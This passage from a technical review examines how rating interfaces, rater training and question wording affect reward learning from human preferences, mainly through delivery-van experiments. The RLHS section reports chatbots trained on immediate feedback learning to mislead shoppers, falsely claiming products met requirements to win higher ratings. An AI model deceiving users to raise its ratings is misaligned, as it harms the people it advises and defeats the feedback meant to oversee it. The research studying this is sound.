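The learned rewards improved too. With the partial-return learner, choices from people who had seen the score led to near-optimal driving more often than choices from the control group at every training-set size except the largest, where the two were equal. The results were similar for the regret learner with choices from people who had seen the regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues judge these results by eye from curves, without a significance test. If the largest training sets gave the learner enough information even from the control group, the display mainly reduced the number of comparisons the learner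 needed.

### The groups compared different pairs

The gain in the learned reward has another possible cause. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues collected the choices in two rounds. In the first, every segment was three moves long. In the second, one of the two segments reached the destination or a sheep in fewer than three moves. The counts of 39, 43 and 42 people match the first round, and the second drew on 25 people who saw the score, 22 who saw the regret and only 8 in the control group. The mix of pairs therefore differed:

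| Number on screen | Both segments full length | One segment ends early | Share that end early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 1,359 | 1,173 | 46% |
| Regret | 1,501 | 1,030 | 41% |
| None | 1,418 | 375 | 21% |

Many of the pairs with an early ending are easy to judge. A van that has just arrived has about 50 more points than one still on the road, and the filter had already removed everyone who chose a collision with a sheep over a segment without one. A data set with more of these pairs could show higher accuracy even if the display had no effect.

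The accuracy results hold despite this objection. Suppose participants in all three groups answered every early-ending pair as the target model predicts. If the groups do equally well on these pairs, this case leaves the smallest difference to attribute to the display. Accuracy on the remaining pairs would then be 54% with the score on screen and 35% without it, and 59% with the regret on screen and 44% without it. The gaps would shrink to 19 and 15 points.

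The partial-return learner's advantage is harder to defend. This learner needs early-ending pairs to detect a constant mistakenly added to the reward for every step. The researchers drew 1,793 choices from each group to match the size of the control data, but the proportion of early-ending pairs still differed. A training set of 100 choices would contain about 46 such pairs if it came from people who saw the score, and about 21 if it came from the control group. In a later experiment, the researchers added 50 early-ending pairs, with answers computed from the true rewards, to every group's data. The partial-return learner then did better on every group's data, including the control group's, while the regret learner did about as well as before. Some of the advantage in the display experiment may therefore come from the pairs rather than the display, and measuring how much would require repeating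 the experiment with matched pairs. The result for regret is more secure, because that learner doesn't depend on early endings in the same way.

For the experiments on training and question wording, the researchers corrected this and gave every group the same 500 pairs.

### Printing an estimate instead

Outside an experiment, nobody knows the true score or regret, so a designer could show raters the learner's current estimate instead. But errors in the estimate would then affect the preferences that are supposed to correct them.

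In the earlier example, segments A and B are each three moves long. A collects two coins and B none, so raters who judge by partial return choose A 88% of the time. If the learner currently estimates that a coin is worth −1, the screen shows −5 for A and −3 for B, and raters who rely on the screen choose B 88% of the time. The learner already predicts this rate, so its estimate stays at −1 however many raters answer.

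If half of the raters follow the screen and half use their own judgment, the choices split evenly, and the learner revises its estimate of a coin's value to 0. If the designer then keeps updating the display and collecting new choices, the next two estimates are 0.40 and 0.65, and later ones approach the true value of 1. The learner therefore corrects a wrong estimate more slowly when some raters follow the screen, and never corrects it when all of them do.

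Raters are probably less likely to ignore a number if they accept it as the goal. In the delivery task they had good reason to accept it, since the experimenters had taught them that the goal was a higher score. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, showed a score to people who hadn't been taught this. Their method starts from a rough reward function, which an engineer or a language model can write, and learns a correction to it from comparisons. In one test, five volunteers compared animations of a simulated robot arm opening a window, with a limit of 400 comparisons. The volunteers were supposed to avoid ties, so the interface showed the total true reward above each animation to help them when they couldn't decide.

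In comparisons like the one that Cao and colleagues illustrate, most volunteers chose the animation with the lower total. They explain that a movement can score well and still look clumsy or indirect to a person. The formula supports this explanation because it rewards the arm for being close to the handle and the window for being close to its open position, and has no term for smooth movement. But Cao and colleagues don't report how many comparisons went this way. No group judged the animations without the number, so the number may have swayed the volunteers in other comparisons. The experiment was designed to compare two learning methods, not to measure the display's effect on choices.

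Volunteers who go against the number they are shown may be failing to conform to partial return, or they may want something that the formula leaves out. The delivery experiment can distinguish these explanations because everyone learned the same rewards, at least if they adopted them as their own goal, but the window experiment can't. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports a user study with the same ambiguity. Its eight participants rated segments of simulated behaviour, and often gave different ratings to segments that had earned similar amounts of reward in the environment. Such disagreements may be the most useful answers in the data for a designer who wants to know what people value, and a display that persuaded people to follow the formula would remove them.

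### Showing what happens next

Showing raters the outcome of a behaviour doesn't require a known reward function, because the raters judge for themselves how good the outcome is.

The simplest way to show raters the outcome is to let the clip run longer, up to the full trajectories that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses, so that raters have less to anticipate. Short clips can also work if both end in the same place. For example, a designer could pair two routes between the same two squares, although such pairs can't show which of two destinations is better.

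If the clips do end in different places, someone has to decide how the agent continues after each clip. Regret assumes the best possible behaviour from that point on, while a recording of an agent in training shows whatever that agent does. Suppose a van's segment ends two moves from the destination, and in the longer recording the van then hits a sheep. Raters will prefer almost any other recording, even though the segment was good. The learner should then score the whole recording, because raters judged all of it.

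The consequences of a language model's answer usually come after the conversation ends. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines chatbots that advise people on what to buy, where to eat or which course to take. A shopper who rates the chatbot at the end of the conversation has to guess how good the purchase will be, mostly from information the chatbot gave. Training on such ratings therefore rewards a chatbot for raising expectations, whether or not the product meets them.

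Liang and colleagues express this as a difference between two averages. Let $U(s)$ be how useful the purchase is to the shopper if the facts are $s$. In simplified form,

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\,[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\,[U(s)],$$

where $b$ stands for the shopper's beliefs after the conversation and $P$ for a simulator's predictions, which the designer can make without showing the simulator the conversation. Suppose a suitable product is worth 1 to the shopper and an unsuitable one −1, and a television has a 10% chance of being suitable. A chatbot that talks the shopper into believing 90% raises the foresight value from −0.8 to 0.8. The hindsight value of buying that television stays at −0.8.

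Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), therefore simulates the decision and its result before asking for feedback. In the shopping task, only the chatbot could see a table with the prices and features of three products. A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shopper. It talked to the chatbot, chose one of the products or none, and then compared two such interactions. In the ordinary version, it compared them straight after the decision, while in the hindsight version it was first told about the result, such as whether the product met the shopper's requirement. For each of the three advisory tasks, Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation.

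The true utility of a decision was 0 if the simulated shopper bought nothing, −1 if the product failed the shopper's requirement, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. With immediate feedback, the shoppers' satisfaction rose during training while their true utility fell below zero. With hindsight, both rose. In one example, a shopper wanted a screen with 8K resolution, which none of the three products had. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that two of them did, while the chatbot trained with hindsight told the shopper that none did.

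Liang and colleagues then tested two finished chatbots on 200 people, with 100 using each. The participants had specific requirements for the product. They rated the service once after deciding whether to buy and again after the buyers had found out whether the product met their requirements. Buyers could then return it.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
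|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from decisions to return the product | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two ratings matter most for designing a rating interface. Before learning the outcome, people rated the chatbots almost equally, although one gave much worse advice. After they learned a single fact about the product, the ratings differed by more than one point. A learner that received only the first set of ratings would have had almost no evidence of which chatbot was better.

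This is good evidence that showing people outcomes moves their judgments closer to what they were supposed to want. It is weaker evidence about training on human feedback, because a language model supplied all the comparisons used to train the chatbots. The training also had an effect outside shopping. On TrustLLM, a set of tests for language models, the version trained on hindsight feedback averaged 0.50 for avoiding hallucination, compared with 0.43 for the version trained on immediate feedback and 0.44 for the original model.

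The display in the human study also left out parts of the outcome. People who bought nothing were told nothing more, so they never found out whether the chatbot had talked them out of a suitable product. Buyers learned that their product met the requirement, but not whether a cheaper one would have. Someone who paid 800 when a suitable product cost 400 had a true utility of 0.5 but no reason to give a low rating. A chatbot trained on such ratings could still mislead people to some extent about things they never find out. In their simulations, Liang and colleagues also tried giving the evaluator complete information, and satisfaction and utility also rose together.

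### When the forecast is wrong

In the human study, the buyers received true facts about the product. A designer who has to simulate outcomes will sometimes show raters false outcomes. Liang and colleagues argue that these errors do less harm than letting the chatbot mislead the rater, because they don't depend on what the chatbot said. The chatbot therefore gains nothing by distorting the rater's expectations.

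The argument works well for random errors. Suppose the simulator reports the wrong result 10% of the time. If one chatbot leads to a suitable purchase in 80% of conversations and another in 40%, raters will see success rates of 74% and 42%. The difference shrinks from 40 percentage points to 32, so the learner needs more comparisons, but the better chatbot still looks better. The order would reverse only if the simulator were wrong more than half the time.

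Errors about particular products are more serious. The simulator's prediction for a given purchase doesn't depend on the conversation, but the conversation influences which purchase the shopper makes. If the simulator wrongly predicts that one television suits everybody, a chatbot can earn good ratings by steering every shopper to it. The chatbot has no incentive to lie about the television's quality, but it can still learn to give bad advice. The designer can catch this by checking the simulator's predictions against some real purchases, and should also check the products that the chatbot recommends most often after training.

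Even a perfect simulator can also mislead the learner when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and pays 100 with a probability of one in 50, so that buying gains 1 on average. Each rater sees one simulated result of buying and compares it with not buying. The 98% of raters who see the ticket lose choose not buying 73% of the time under the logistic rule, while the 2% who see it win nearly always choose buying. Overall, about 72% of the choices go against buying. A learner that records only the advice and the choice will infer that buying is a mistake, although raters who saw the average gain would favour it 73% of the time.

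The designer can avoid this by showing raters many possible results at once, or by recording which result each rater saw and training the learner on that. The shopping task doesn't have the problem, because whether a given television has 8K resolution is fixed. Medical and financial advice would have it all the time, because good advice in those fields often turns out badly and bad advice sometimes turns out well.

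## Experiments that train raters to compute a chosen quantity

If raters can calculate a score themselves, the interface doesn't have to show it, so the designer doesn't need to know the true rewards while people compare real behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore taught one group to calculate partial return and another to calculate regret, and asked both to compare segments with no numbers on the screen.

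### The lesson

The participants came from Prolific, an online service that recruits people for research studies. All of them first learned the delivery task by driving the van on practice maps, where they saw the partial return of their own driving under the name "score so far". The control group had no further lesson. The partial-return group continued as follows:

1. They learned how to calculate the score so far and worked it out for three segments, with feedback.
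2. They compared six pairs of segments without any advice on how to choose.
3. They learned the rule that the path with the higher score so far is better, studied a worked example and compared six more pairs. After each answer, right or wrong, the interface explained which path was better and why.
4. They learned how not to choose. The instructions warned them not to pick a path because the van looked likely to earn more later. They then compared another six pairs with feedback.
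5. They tried out the map for the main task and compared 50 pairs on it without feedback. The question was "which path has the highest score so far?"

The lesson on regret had the same structure but introduced two more quantities. The "biggest possible score increase" is the most the van can still earn from where the segment ends. Adding it to the score so far gives the "biggest possible final score". In the earlier example, segment A collects two coins but ends further from the goal, and segment B drives straight towards it:

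| Quantity | Segment A | Segment B |
|---|---|---|
| Score so far | −1 | −3 |
| Biggest possible score increase | 44 | 48 |
| Biggest possible final score | 43 | 45 |

Both segments start from a square worth 45, so their regrets are 2 and 0. When two segments start in the same place, the one with the higher possible final score has the lower regret. Participants never had to calculate the value of the start, but they did have to find the best route from the end of each segment, which is the hard part of this task.

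Both groups practised on the same pairs, including some where the two rules favour different segments. In the final question, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the regret group had to say which path had the highest "biggest possible final score". The results therefore measure the combined effect of the lesson and a question that names the quantity.

The lesson roughly doubled the length of the session. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues paid each rater $7.50 in this experiment and $3.75 in a later one without lessons, aiming for $15 an hour both times, so the lesson took about a quarter of an hour. For the extra $3.75, a designer could pay a second, untrained person to compare another 50 pairs. The lesson would be better value if trained raters went on to make thousands of comparisons and kept following the rule.

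### Results on the same task

Ten people in each group compared the same 500 pairs, 50 pairs each.

| Target preference model | Noiseless accuracy, control group | Noiseless accuracy, trained group |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |

Without training, people's choices already matched regret much more often than partial return. The lesson on partial return therefore had to change how they chose, while the lesson on regret mostly had to make them more consistent. Both trained groups were about as accurate as the people who had seen the numbers on screen. The two experiments used different pairs, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a short lesson can work about as well as doing the calculation for the rater.

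As in the display experiment, better memory for the rewards can't explain the whole effect. The regret model predicted the partial-return group less well than the control group, so the partial-return lesson did change the rule people used. The evidence for the regret lesson is less clear, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also rank the regret group ahead of the control group for fit to partial return. Some of the regret group's gain may come from extra practice with the rewards.

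The gain for regret is also less certain statistically. The paper reports p-values of 0.0012 for partial return and 0.0025 for regret, from a test that compares the numbers of matching choices. Repeating that test with the published percentages and counts gives a p-value well below 0.0012 for partial return, but about 0.02 for regret. Both calculations treat the choices as independent, although they came from only ten people per group. If individual accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, two groups of ten would differ by at least 6.6 points, the gain for regret, about one time in seven even if the lesson had no effect. A difference of 21.8 points, the gain for partial return, would still be very unlikely.

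The researchers also excluded people unevenly. Using checks of understanding like those in the display experiment, they removed 9 of 19 people from the control group, 9 of 19 from the partial-return group and 1 of 11 from the regret group, and recruited replacements. The longer lesson on regret may have taught people the task better, or the regret group may have happened to recruit people who understood it more easily. Either way, if people who understand the rules also follow regret more closely, keeping only the half or so of the control group's recruits who passed the checks, but nearly all of the regret group's, would make the lesson on regret look less effective than it was.

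Accuracy in practice didn't predict who would follow the regret rule later. Among the ten people in that group, the correlation between accuracy on the last six practice pairs and accuracy on the 50 real pairs was −0.14. With so few people, a moderate relationship could easily go unnoticed, but these results give a designer no reason to select raters with a six-question quiz.

### When better conformance gave a worse reward

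With the regret learner, choices from the regret group led to near-optimal driving more often than choices from the control group. The partial-return learner did worse with choices from people trained to follow partial return than with the control group's choices, even though the trained group's choices fit its assumption much better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that all the training interventions improved the learned reward, but they mark this case in their summary table as a change in the wrong direction.

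The researchers blame this on a shortage of pairs with an early ending. The partial-return learner needs such pairs to detect a constant added to every step's reward. In the display experiment, 46% of the partial-return group's pairs had an early ending. For the training experiment, the researchers generated segments from random moves to be more realistic, and only 72 of the 500 pairs (14%) had one. A training set of 50 choices would contain about seven such pairs.

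They tested this explanation by adding 50 pairs to every group's data. In each pair, one van reached the destination in fewer than three moves and the other was still driving after three. The partial-return learner then produced near-optimal driving more often at every training-set size, whichever group's choices it learned from.

The test supports their explanation, but the added answers were unusually helpful. A program had calculated them from the true rewards, so they contained no errors, and the better segment was always the shorter one. A learner can fit such answers with a large reward for the destination, a penalty for each move, or both, and all of these encourage the van to finish. Fifty pairs like these would probably improve many data sets, whatever their original weakness. In practice, raters would have to judge such pairs, which should be easy.

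The partial-return learner also did well with choices from the regret group, although those people were following a different rule. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that it learned the optimal advantage instead of the reward, an effect Knox and colleagues described in 2023, but they leave the question open. However, the learned reward in these experiments is a weighted sum of features, like the true reward. If those features are only the events that earn or lose points, their weights can't fully express advantage, which depends on where the van is.

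### Moving to a new task

So far, participants had compared segments from the task in which they had learned the rule, but a designer will usually want to train raters on a simple task with known rewards and then use them on a task whose rewards nobody has written down. In a follow-up experiment with another ten people per group, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave the same lessons with the delivery van and then introduced a spaceship that had to reach Earth. The spaceship lost 5 points for an ordinary square, 15 for an asteroid field and 1 for space junk, and gained 3 for a gold nugget. Participants learned these values before comparing its routes. The control group learned about both tasks but got no lesson on how to choose.

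The lesson on partial return transferred to the spaceship task. Noiseless accuracy was 86.3% in the trained group and 60.0% in the control group, and the partial-return learner produced near-optimal behaviour more often with the trained group's choices. The lesson on regret didn't raise accuracy, which was 72.6% in the trained group and 72.9% in the control group. The spaceship task may suit partial return because an asteroid field deducts 10 points more than an ordinary square, while brick in the van task deducts only 1 point more than white road. Bigger differences are easier to notice without careful addition. Both tasks were small grids with a destination, obstacles and things to collect, so the result doesn't show that people could apply the rule to a robot arm or a conversation.

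Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the regret group was tired after a demanding lesson followed by a second set of rules. They asked both trained groups about this afterwards, on scales from 1 to 7:

| Average answer | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty focusing (7 = very difficult) | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Own skill at working out the quantity (7 = very good) | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Agreement with the rule (7 = always) | 4.8 | 6.6 |

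All three differences were statistically significant. In the first training experiment, where both lessons worked, the groups hadn't differed significantly in their answers about focus or skill.

An average of 2.4 still means that people found it fairly easy to focus, so the survey is weak evidence of exhaustion. Their lower confidence in their own skill suggests a simpler explanation, which is that finding the best route through an unfamiliar map with unfamiliar costs is hard even for someone who isn't tired. If fatigue was the cause, accuracy should fall over the 50 comparisons and a break before the second task should help, whereas a break would do little if the calculation was too hard.

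Their other explanation is that the control group already followed regret so closely that training could improve little. They write that untrained people conformed to regret more closely than trained people conformed to partial return. That may be true of the cross-entropy loss, but the order is reversed for noiseless accuracy, which was 72.9% for untrained people under regret and 86.3% for trained people under partial return. People can evidently follow an easy rule more closely than the control group followed regret, so there was room for improvement in principle.

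The regret learner produced near-optimal behaviour more often from the regret group's choices than from the control group's, even though the regret group's choices matched regret no better. One possible reason is that accuracy doesn't distinguish between errors that cancel out and errors that distort the learned reward. Suppose two groups each compare 100 pairs that differ only in an asteroid field and 100 that differ only in a gold nugget, and both answer 75% correctly overall. If the first group gets 75 of each kind right, the learned reward is negative for asteroid fields and positive for gold. If the second gets all the asteroid pairs right but only 50 of the gold pairs, the learned reward for gold is zero.

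The improvement could also be due to chance. The researchers split each group's choices into training sets in ten ways, but each time the choices came from the same ten people. Repeating the split shows how much the result depends on which choices the learner gets, but not how much it would change with ten other people. A single improvement of this kind, without any improvement in conformance, is weak evidence that the lesson helped.

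### Following a rule without believing it

In the first training experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also asked how often people agreed with the rule they had learned. The average was 4.2 out of 7 for partial return and 6.3 for regret. The partial-return group rated the explanations 5.8 out of 7 for helpfulness, so they didn't seem to dislike the teaching. They understood the rule and mostly followed it, but often thought the other path was better.

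This was possible because the final question, "Which path has the highest score so far?", no longer asked for the raters' opinion. Anyone who knows the rewards can calculate the correct answer. If a rater thinks the van about to reach the destination is doing better, the answer won't show it. The designer loses little by this in the delivery task, because the experimenters supplied the reward values. But a rater who judges a real robot has no table of points to add up, and must first decide how much a spilled drink or a slow movement matters.

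The agreement scores also suggest which lesson raters are more likely to keep following without supervision. Raters find regret hard to calculate, but it matches what they already think they should judge. Partial return is easy to calculate, but raters have to keep setting aside their own view of what will happen next. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest training people to judge regret by quick intuition instead of explicit calculation. The control groups' choices support this idea, since they matched regret about 70% of the time without any lesson.

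### Teaching people to teach robots

Researchers who train robots from demonstrations have faced the same choice between improving the learner and improving the person. *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2014) gave people instructions derived from optimal teaching algorithms. In its first experiment, 160 people taught a simulated robot to recognise a kind of face. For example, an angry face had raised outer eyebrows and a mouth turned down, and up to 14 other features didn't matter. The robot ruled out every definition that contradicted an example.

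Four well-chosen examples are enough to teach the angry face. The teacher shows one angry face, then another that differs in every irrelevant feature, and then two faces that each have just one relevant feature wrong. Half the participants received these steps as instructions. The others received no guidance, but were told that whoever trained the best robot with the fewest examples would earn a bonus.

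After the minimum number of examples needed to teach the concept, the robots' average accuracy was 0.82 with guidance and 0.39 without it. By the end, 41 of the 80 guided people had taught the concept completely, compared with 17 of the 80 unguided people. Only 17 guided people followed the steps perfectly, although 57 reported no problems, so some evidently made mistakes without noticing. Those who reported difficulty often forgot which features they had already changed. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest an interface that stores earlier examples, or a robot that asks for the remaining ones.

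They also tested a looser rule on the same faces, which was to make the angry faces very different from each other and the others almost angry. It worked better than no guidance but less well than the exact steps, partly because people didn't know when to stop. This is a reason for caution about replacing the calculation of regret with intuition, though the cases differ because the exact steps for teaching faces mainly require a good memory, while calculating regret requires a search for the best route.

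This kind of guidance is less risky than training raters to follow a preference model. The interface labelled every face correctly, so the instructions could only affect which examples the robot received. The equivalent for comparisons is to choose better pairs, which the partial-return learner also needed.

Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025), in *Training People to Reward Robots*, come closer to reward learning. Their participants saw a robot arm's position and its next movement, and used a slider to give the movement a numerical reward. The first skill was to reach a point. With distances in millimetres, the correct reward was

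$$-0.01\,(\text{distance to target}^2 + \text{length of movement}^2).$$

When the arm is 30 mm from the target, staying still earns −9. Moving 30 mm straight to the target earns −18, and so does moving 30 mm directly away. The learning program itself works out the later benefits of each movement, so the person should reward only the current step. Most people would probably give a higher reward for the movement that reaches the target. In this training, as in the lesson on partial return, they have to learn not to reward progress.

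Sun and colleagues had ten people practise with a second slider that showed the correct reward, and another ten practise without it. The guided group's error fell by 83% on the skill they had practised and by 64% on a new skill, which was reaching a line. The unguided group didn't improve significantly. The paper reports p-values as small as one in ten trillion for the guided group's improvement. No standard version of the test used can produce such a value from ten people, so the researchers must have counted individual rewards as separate observations.

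The robot's movements also became 89% more accurate on the practised skill. They became 70% more accurate on the new skill, but this change was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), although Sun and colleagues present it as an improvement in their abstract. They suggest that the robot's path is a poor measure of the teaching on the new skill because several ways of moving earn the same total reward. In the spaceship task, by contrast, the lesson on regret improved the learned reward but not people's answers. Only the lesson on partial return improved both on a new task.

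The new skill also used the same penalty for long movements, so participants could reuse much of what they had memorised. And the correct slider taught them the designer's reward function, so someone who thought a fast, direct movement was worth the effort would have learned to give it a low score. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to avoid this by separating the lesson about values from the lesson about how to compare.

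Correcting people's answers afterwards may take less effort than training them. *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (2021) describes MIND MELD, a method for people who correct a robot's actions. Each person first completes calibration tasks, which a program uses to learn how that person's corrections tend to go wrong. The program then adjusts the person's later corrections, which made them 63% better. Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay (2023), in *Reciprocal MIND MELD*, propose that the robot also use what it learns about a person's teaching to show them how to give better demonstrations. Such lessons could focus on each person's own mistakes, whereas everyone learning a given rule in the delivery experiment got the same lesson.

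Better human performance may help only a learner that can use it. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026), three groups of beginners controlled a robot hand remotely. One group saw the hand's real shape, and another saw points at its joints and fingertips, with the thumb and index finger emphasised. The group that saw points completed 441 of 600 attempts, compared with 320 of 600 for the group that saw the real shape. But when the robot's control program was trained on the former group's demonstrations and its input was a cloud of points representing the scene, it succeeded 46.3% of the time, the lowest rate of the three groups. When its input was the same joint and fingertip points that the operators had seen, it succeeded 57.3% of the time, the highest rate of the three.

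## Experiments that reword the question or change raters' beliefs about the agent

Rewording a question takes a designer almost no effort. It may also explain part of the lessons' effect, since the lessons came with a reworded question. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore tested the wording by itself.

### Changing one sentence

Participants learned the delivery task the way the control group did in the training experiment, with no lesson on how to compare segments. Each participant then judged up to 50 of the same 500 pairs. This experiment's control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", and each of the other two groups answered a question aimed at one of the preference models.

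| Target preference model | Question | Noiseless accuracy | Control group, same target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | 65.2% | 54.8% |
| Regret | "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | 68.7% | 69.9% |

Each group had nine people. The researchers wanted ten, but they couldn't find a tenth person for the regret question who passed the comprehension checks soon enough to be sure the pool of available participants hadn't changed.

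The question about immediate outcomes raised accuracy by 10 points, about half as much as the lesson on partial return. It also lowered the cross-entropy loss significantly (p < 0.05). The question about decision-making lowered the loss very slightly (p = 0.685), but accuracy fell by about a point. The paper's summary table nevertheless lists this drop in accuracy as a small move in the intended direction.

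People asked about immediate outcomes still looked ahead. In all three groups, the value of the square where a segment ended influenced people's choices. One reason may be that "immediate outcomes" is vague. A van that has just moved next to its destination has achieved something immediately, even though it hasn't earned the points yet.

To choose the wording, the researchers proposed questions, the first author picked three for each target, and all of them ranked the three by how well they expected each to work. One question that lost the vote was "Which path would be better if the task ended after the path?" This is closer to the definition of partial return, because it sets the value of the final square to zero. Another possibility was to ask untrained people which path had the highest "score so far", a number that everyone had seen during practice. Comparing their answers with the trained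 group's would show how much the lesson adds to the question.

The regret question had less room to increase agreement with regret, since the control group already matched it in 70% of its choices. People may already have been judging the agent's decision-making without being asked to.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that when the learner assumed the matching preference model, rewards learned from either question produced near-optimal driving more often than rewards learned from the control question. The regret question did this without clearly improving conformance. The partial-return question improved the learned reward, whereas the partial-return lesson had made it worse. The researchers attributed the lesson's failure to a shortage of pairs with an early ending, but the wording experiment used the same pairs. The shortage can explain why the partial-return learner struggles in general,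 but not why the question helped and the lesson hurt.

### Adding chance to the task

Nothing is random in the original delivery task, so regret and change in expected return predict the same choices. To make the predictions differ, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added tunnels to the map. A van that enters a tunnel comes out of another one, chosen at random, at no extra cost. Entering is a good idea only when the van is far from its destination.

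Suppose a van stands on a square worth 40 and receives a reward of −1 for moving into a tunnel. The three possible exits are worth 48, 42 and 33, or 41 on average, so entering is worth 40, the same as the square, and is an optimal move. The regret is 0 at every exit, but the change in expected return is +7, +1 or −8. A rater who judges decisions should treat the three segments as equally good, while a rater who judges outcomes should prefer the one that ends at the exit worth 48.

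Ten people per group compared segments on the new map. The control and regret questions stayed the same. For change in expected return, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping to draw attention both to the rewards in the segment and to where the van ended up.

| Target preference model | Noiseless accuracy with the targeted question | Control group, same target |
|---|---|---|
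| Change in expected return | 69.4% | 67.8% |
| Regret | 61.2% | 65.9% |

Neither question moved people significantly towards its target. The loss fell slightly for both, with p-values of 0.876 for change in expected return and 0.412 for regret. Accuracy under regret fell by almost 5 points.

The question aimed at change in expected return had one significant effect, which was to make people's choices fit regret, rather than the intended model, better than the control group's choices did. The paper gives the p-value as below 0.05 in one place and below 0.01 in another. The researchers weren't looking for this effect, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. A plausible explanation is that "Which path do you prefer to start with?" can mean "Which path would you choose at the start?", when it isn't yet known where the tunnel leads. Someone who reads the question that way will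 judge the decision to enter the tunnel, as regret requires, and ignore the luck.

With this question, the learner that assumed change in expected return produced near-optimal driving more often than with the control question. The regret question helped the learner that assumed regret only with larger training sets; with smaller ones, it made no difference or worsened results.

If people can misread a question this easily, a designer should try several wordings on a small group before collecting data. The delivery task is convenient for this because the experimenters know which answer each preference model predicts.

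### The instructions in the 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues had already used a question much like the one about immediate outcomes. They asked contractors to select the clip "in which better things happen" and to decide based only on what they saw in it (the instructions are in their appendix).

Some of the details fit partial return closely. Contractors were to treat an Atari clip as average play if it began after the agent had died, but as definitely bad if it might contain even one frame of the agent dying. A death therefore counted only against the clip in which it happened, just as partial return counts a penalty only in the segment where the agent receives it.

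The guide for Reacher, a simulated arm that has to stay close to a target, explained how to combine good and bad moments. An arm that was near for a while and then far away was worse than one that stayed at an intermediate distance. This rule amounts to partial return with a penalty that grows faster than the distance. If the penalty is the square of the distance, an arm at distance 0 for one step and 10 for the next has a total penalty of 100, while an arm that stays at 5 for both steps has a total penalty of 50.

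Other instructions were less strict. In the task with two linked pendulums on a cart, the guide said that the cart should try to swing the pendulums back up if they fell. A rater who gives credit for trying is considering the result the attempt could lead to, unless the reward function itself values the attempt.

No group worked without these instructions, so the experiments can't show how much the instructions changed people's choices. Following them completely might not have helped. According to OpenAI's web page about the work, *Learning from human preferences*, agents sometimes learned better from human feedback than from the environment's own reward because people shaped the reward better. Shaping means rewarding steps that lead towards a goal, as the contractors did in Enduro.

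Christiano and colleagues also avoided the problem that the partial-return learner had in the delivery task. Because an ending can reveal information about the task, they removed episodes of varying length and replaced the endings with penalties. When an agent can't make an episode longer or shorter, adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change which behaviour is best, so their learner didn't need pairs with an early ending.

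### What raters expect the agent to do next

Under the 2017 instructions, it doesn't matter what raters expect to happen after the clip, but regret assumes that they expect optimal behaviour. The phrase "better decision-making" doesn't express this assumption. One of the questions that lost the vote, "Which path is more likely to be taken by an expert?", would have come closer to expressing it.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, examine how raters' preferences depend on what they expect the agent to do. Their example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but a rater who expects the car to make mistakes should prefer the long road.

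Their preference model replaces optimal behaviour in the regret formula with the behaviour that the rater expects. If $b$ is the expected policy, the score of a segment is

$$f(\sigma) = \sum_t \gamma^t \big[Q^{b}(s_t,a_t) - V^{b}(s_t)\big],$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $Q^b$ and $V^b$ are the values of actions and states if the agent follows $b$ afterwards. If $b$ is optimal, this is minus the regret, apart from the discounting. Marklund and Van Roy's model also allows for mistaken raters, but they were concerned with mistakes about the environment, whereas these raters may be mistaken about the agent.

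A smaller example shows why the rater's belief about the agent matters. An agent first chooses between a safe route worth 0 and a risky route, where it must then choose between an option that earns 10 and one that loses 10. If the agent makes the right second choice with probability $p$, the risky route is worth $20p - 10$, which is 10 for a perfect agent and −4 for one that chooses correctly 30% of the time. A rater who compares only the first moves and assumes a perfect agent will steer the second agent onto the risky route, where it usually loses 10.

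### Which beliefs raters ought to hold

Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief about the agent as the one that, when raters hold it, leads to the best agent after training, given a fixed set of pairs to compare. This can differ from an accurate belief about the current agent, because the raters' answers will change the agent. If the raters in the example also compare the two second choices, the agent can learn to make the right one, and the risky route becomes the better choice. Raters should assume optimal behaviour if their answers are unlimited and error-free and the agent can learn any policy, but they may do better to assume worse behaviour if the data or the agent is limited.

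Finding the ideal belief can require knowledge that nobody has before training, such as how the learning algorithm will respond to each possible set of answers. Dandekar and colleagues therefore also ask how much a wrong belief costs. Suppose a rater's estimate of the value of one action differs from the ideal by $\delta$. For comparisons of single steps, they state that

$$J(\pi_\delta) \ge J(\pi^*_{\text{post}}) - \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma},$$

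where $J$ is the average discounted return, $\pi^*_{\text{post}}$ is the agent trained on ideal preferences and $\pi_\delta$ is the agent trained on this rater's preferences. The result assumes that raters make no random errors and that the agent learns to respect every preference. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 1 could reduce the return by up to 100.

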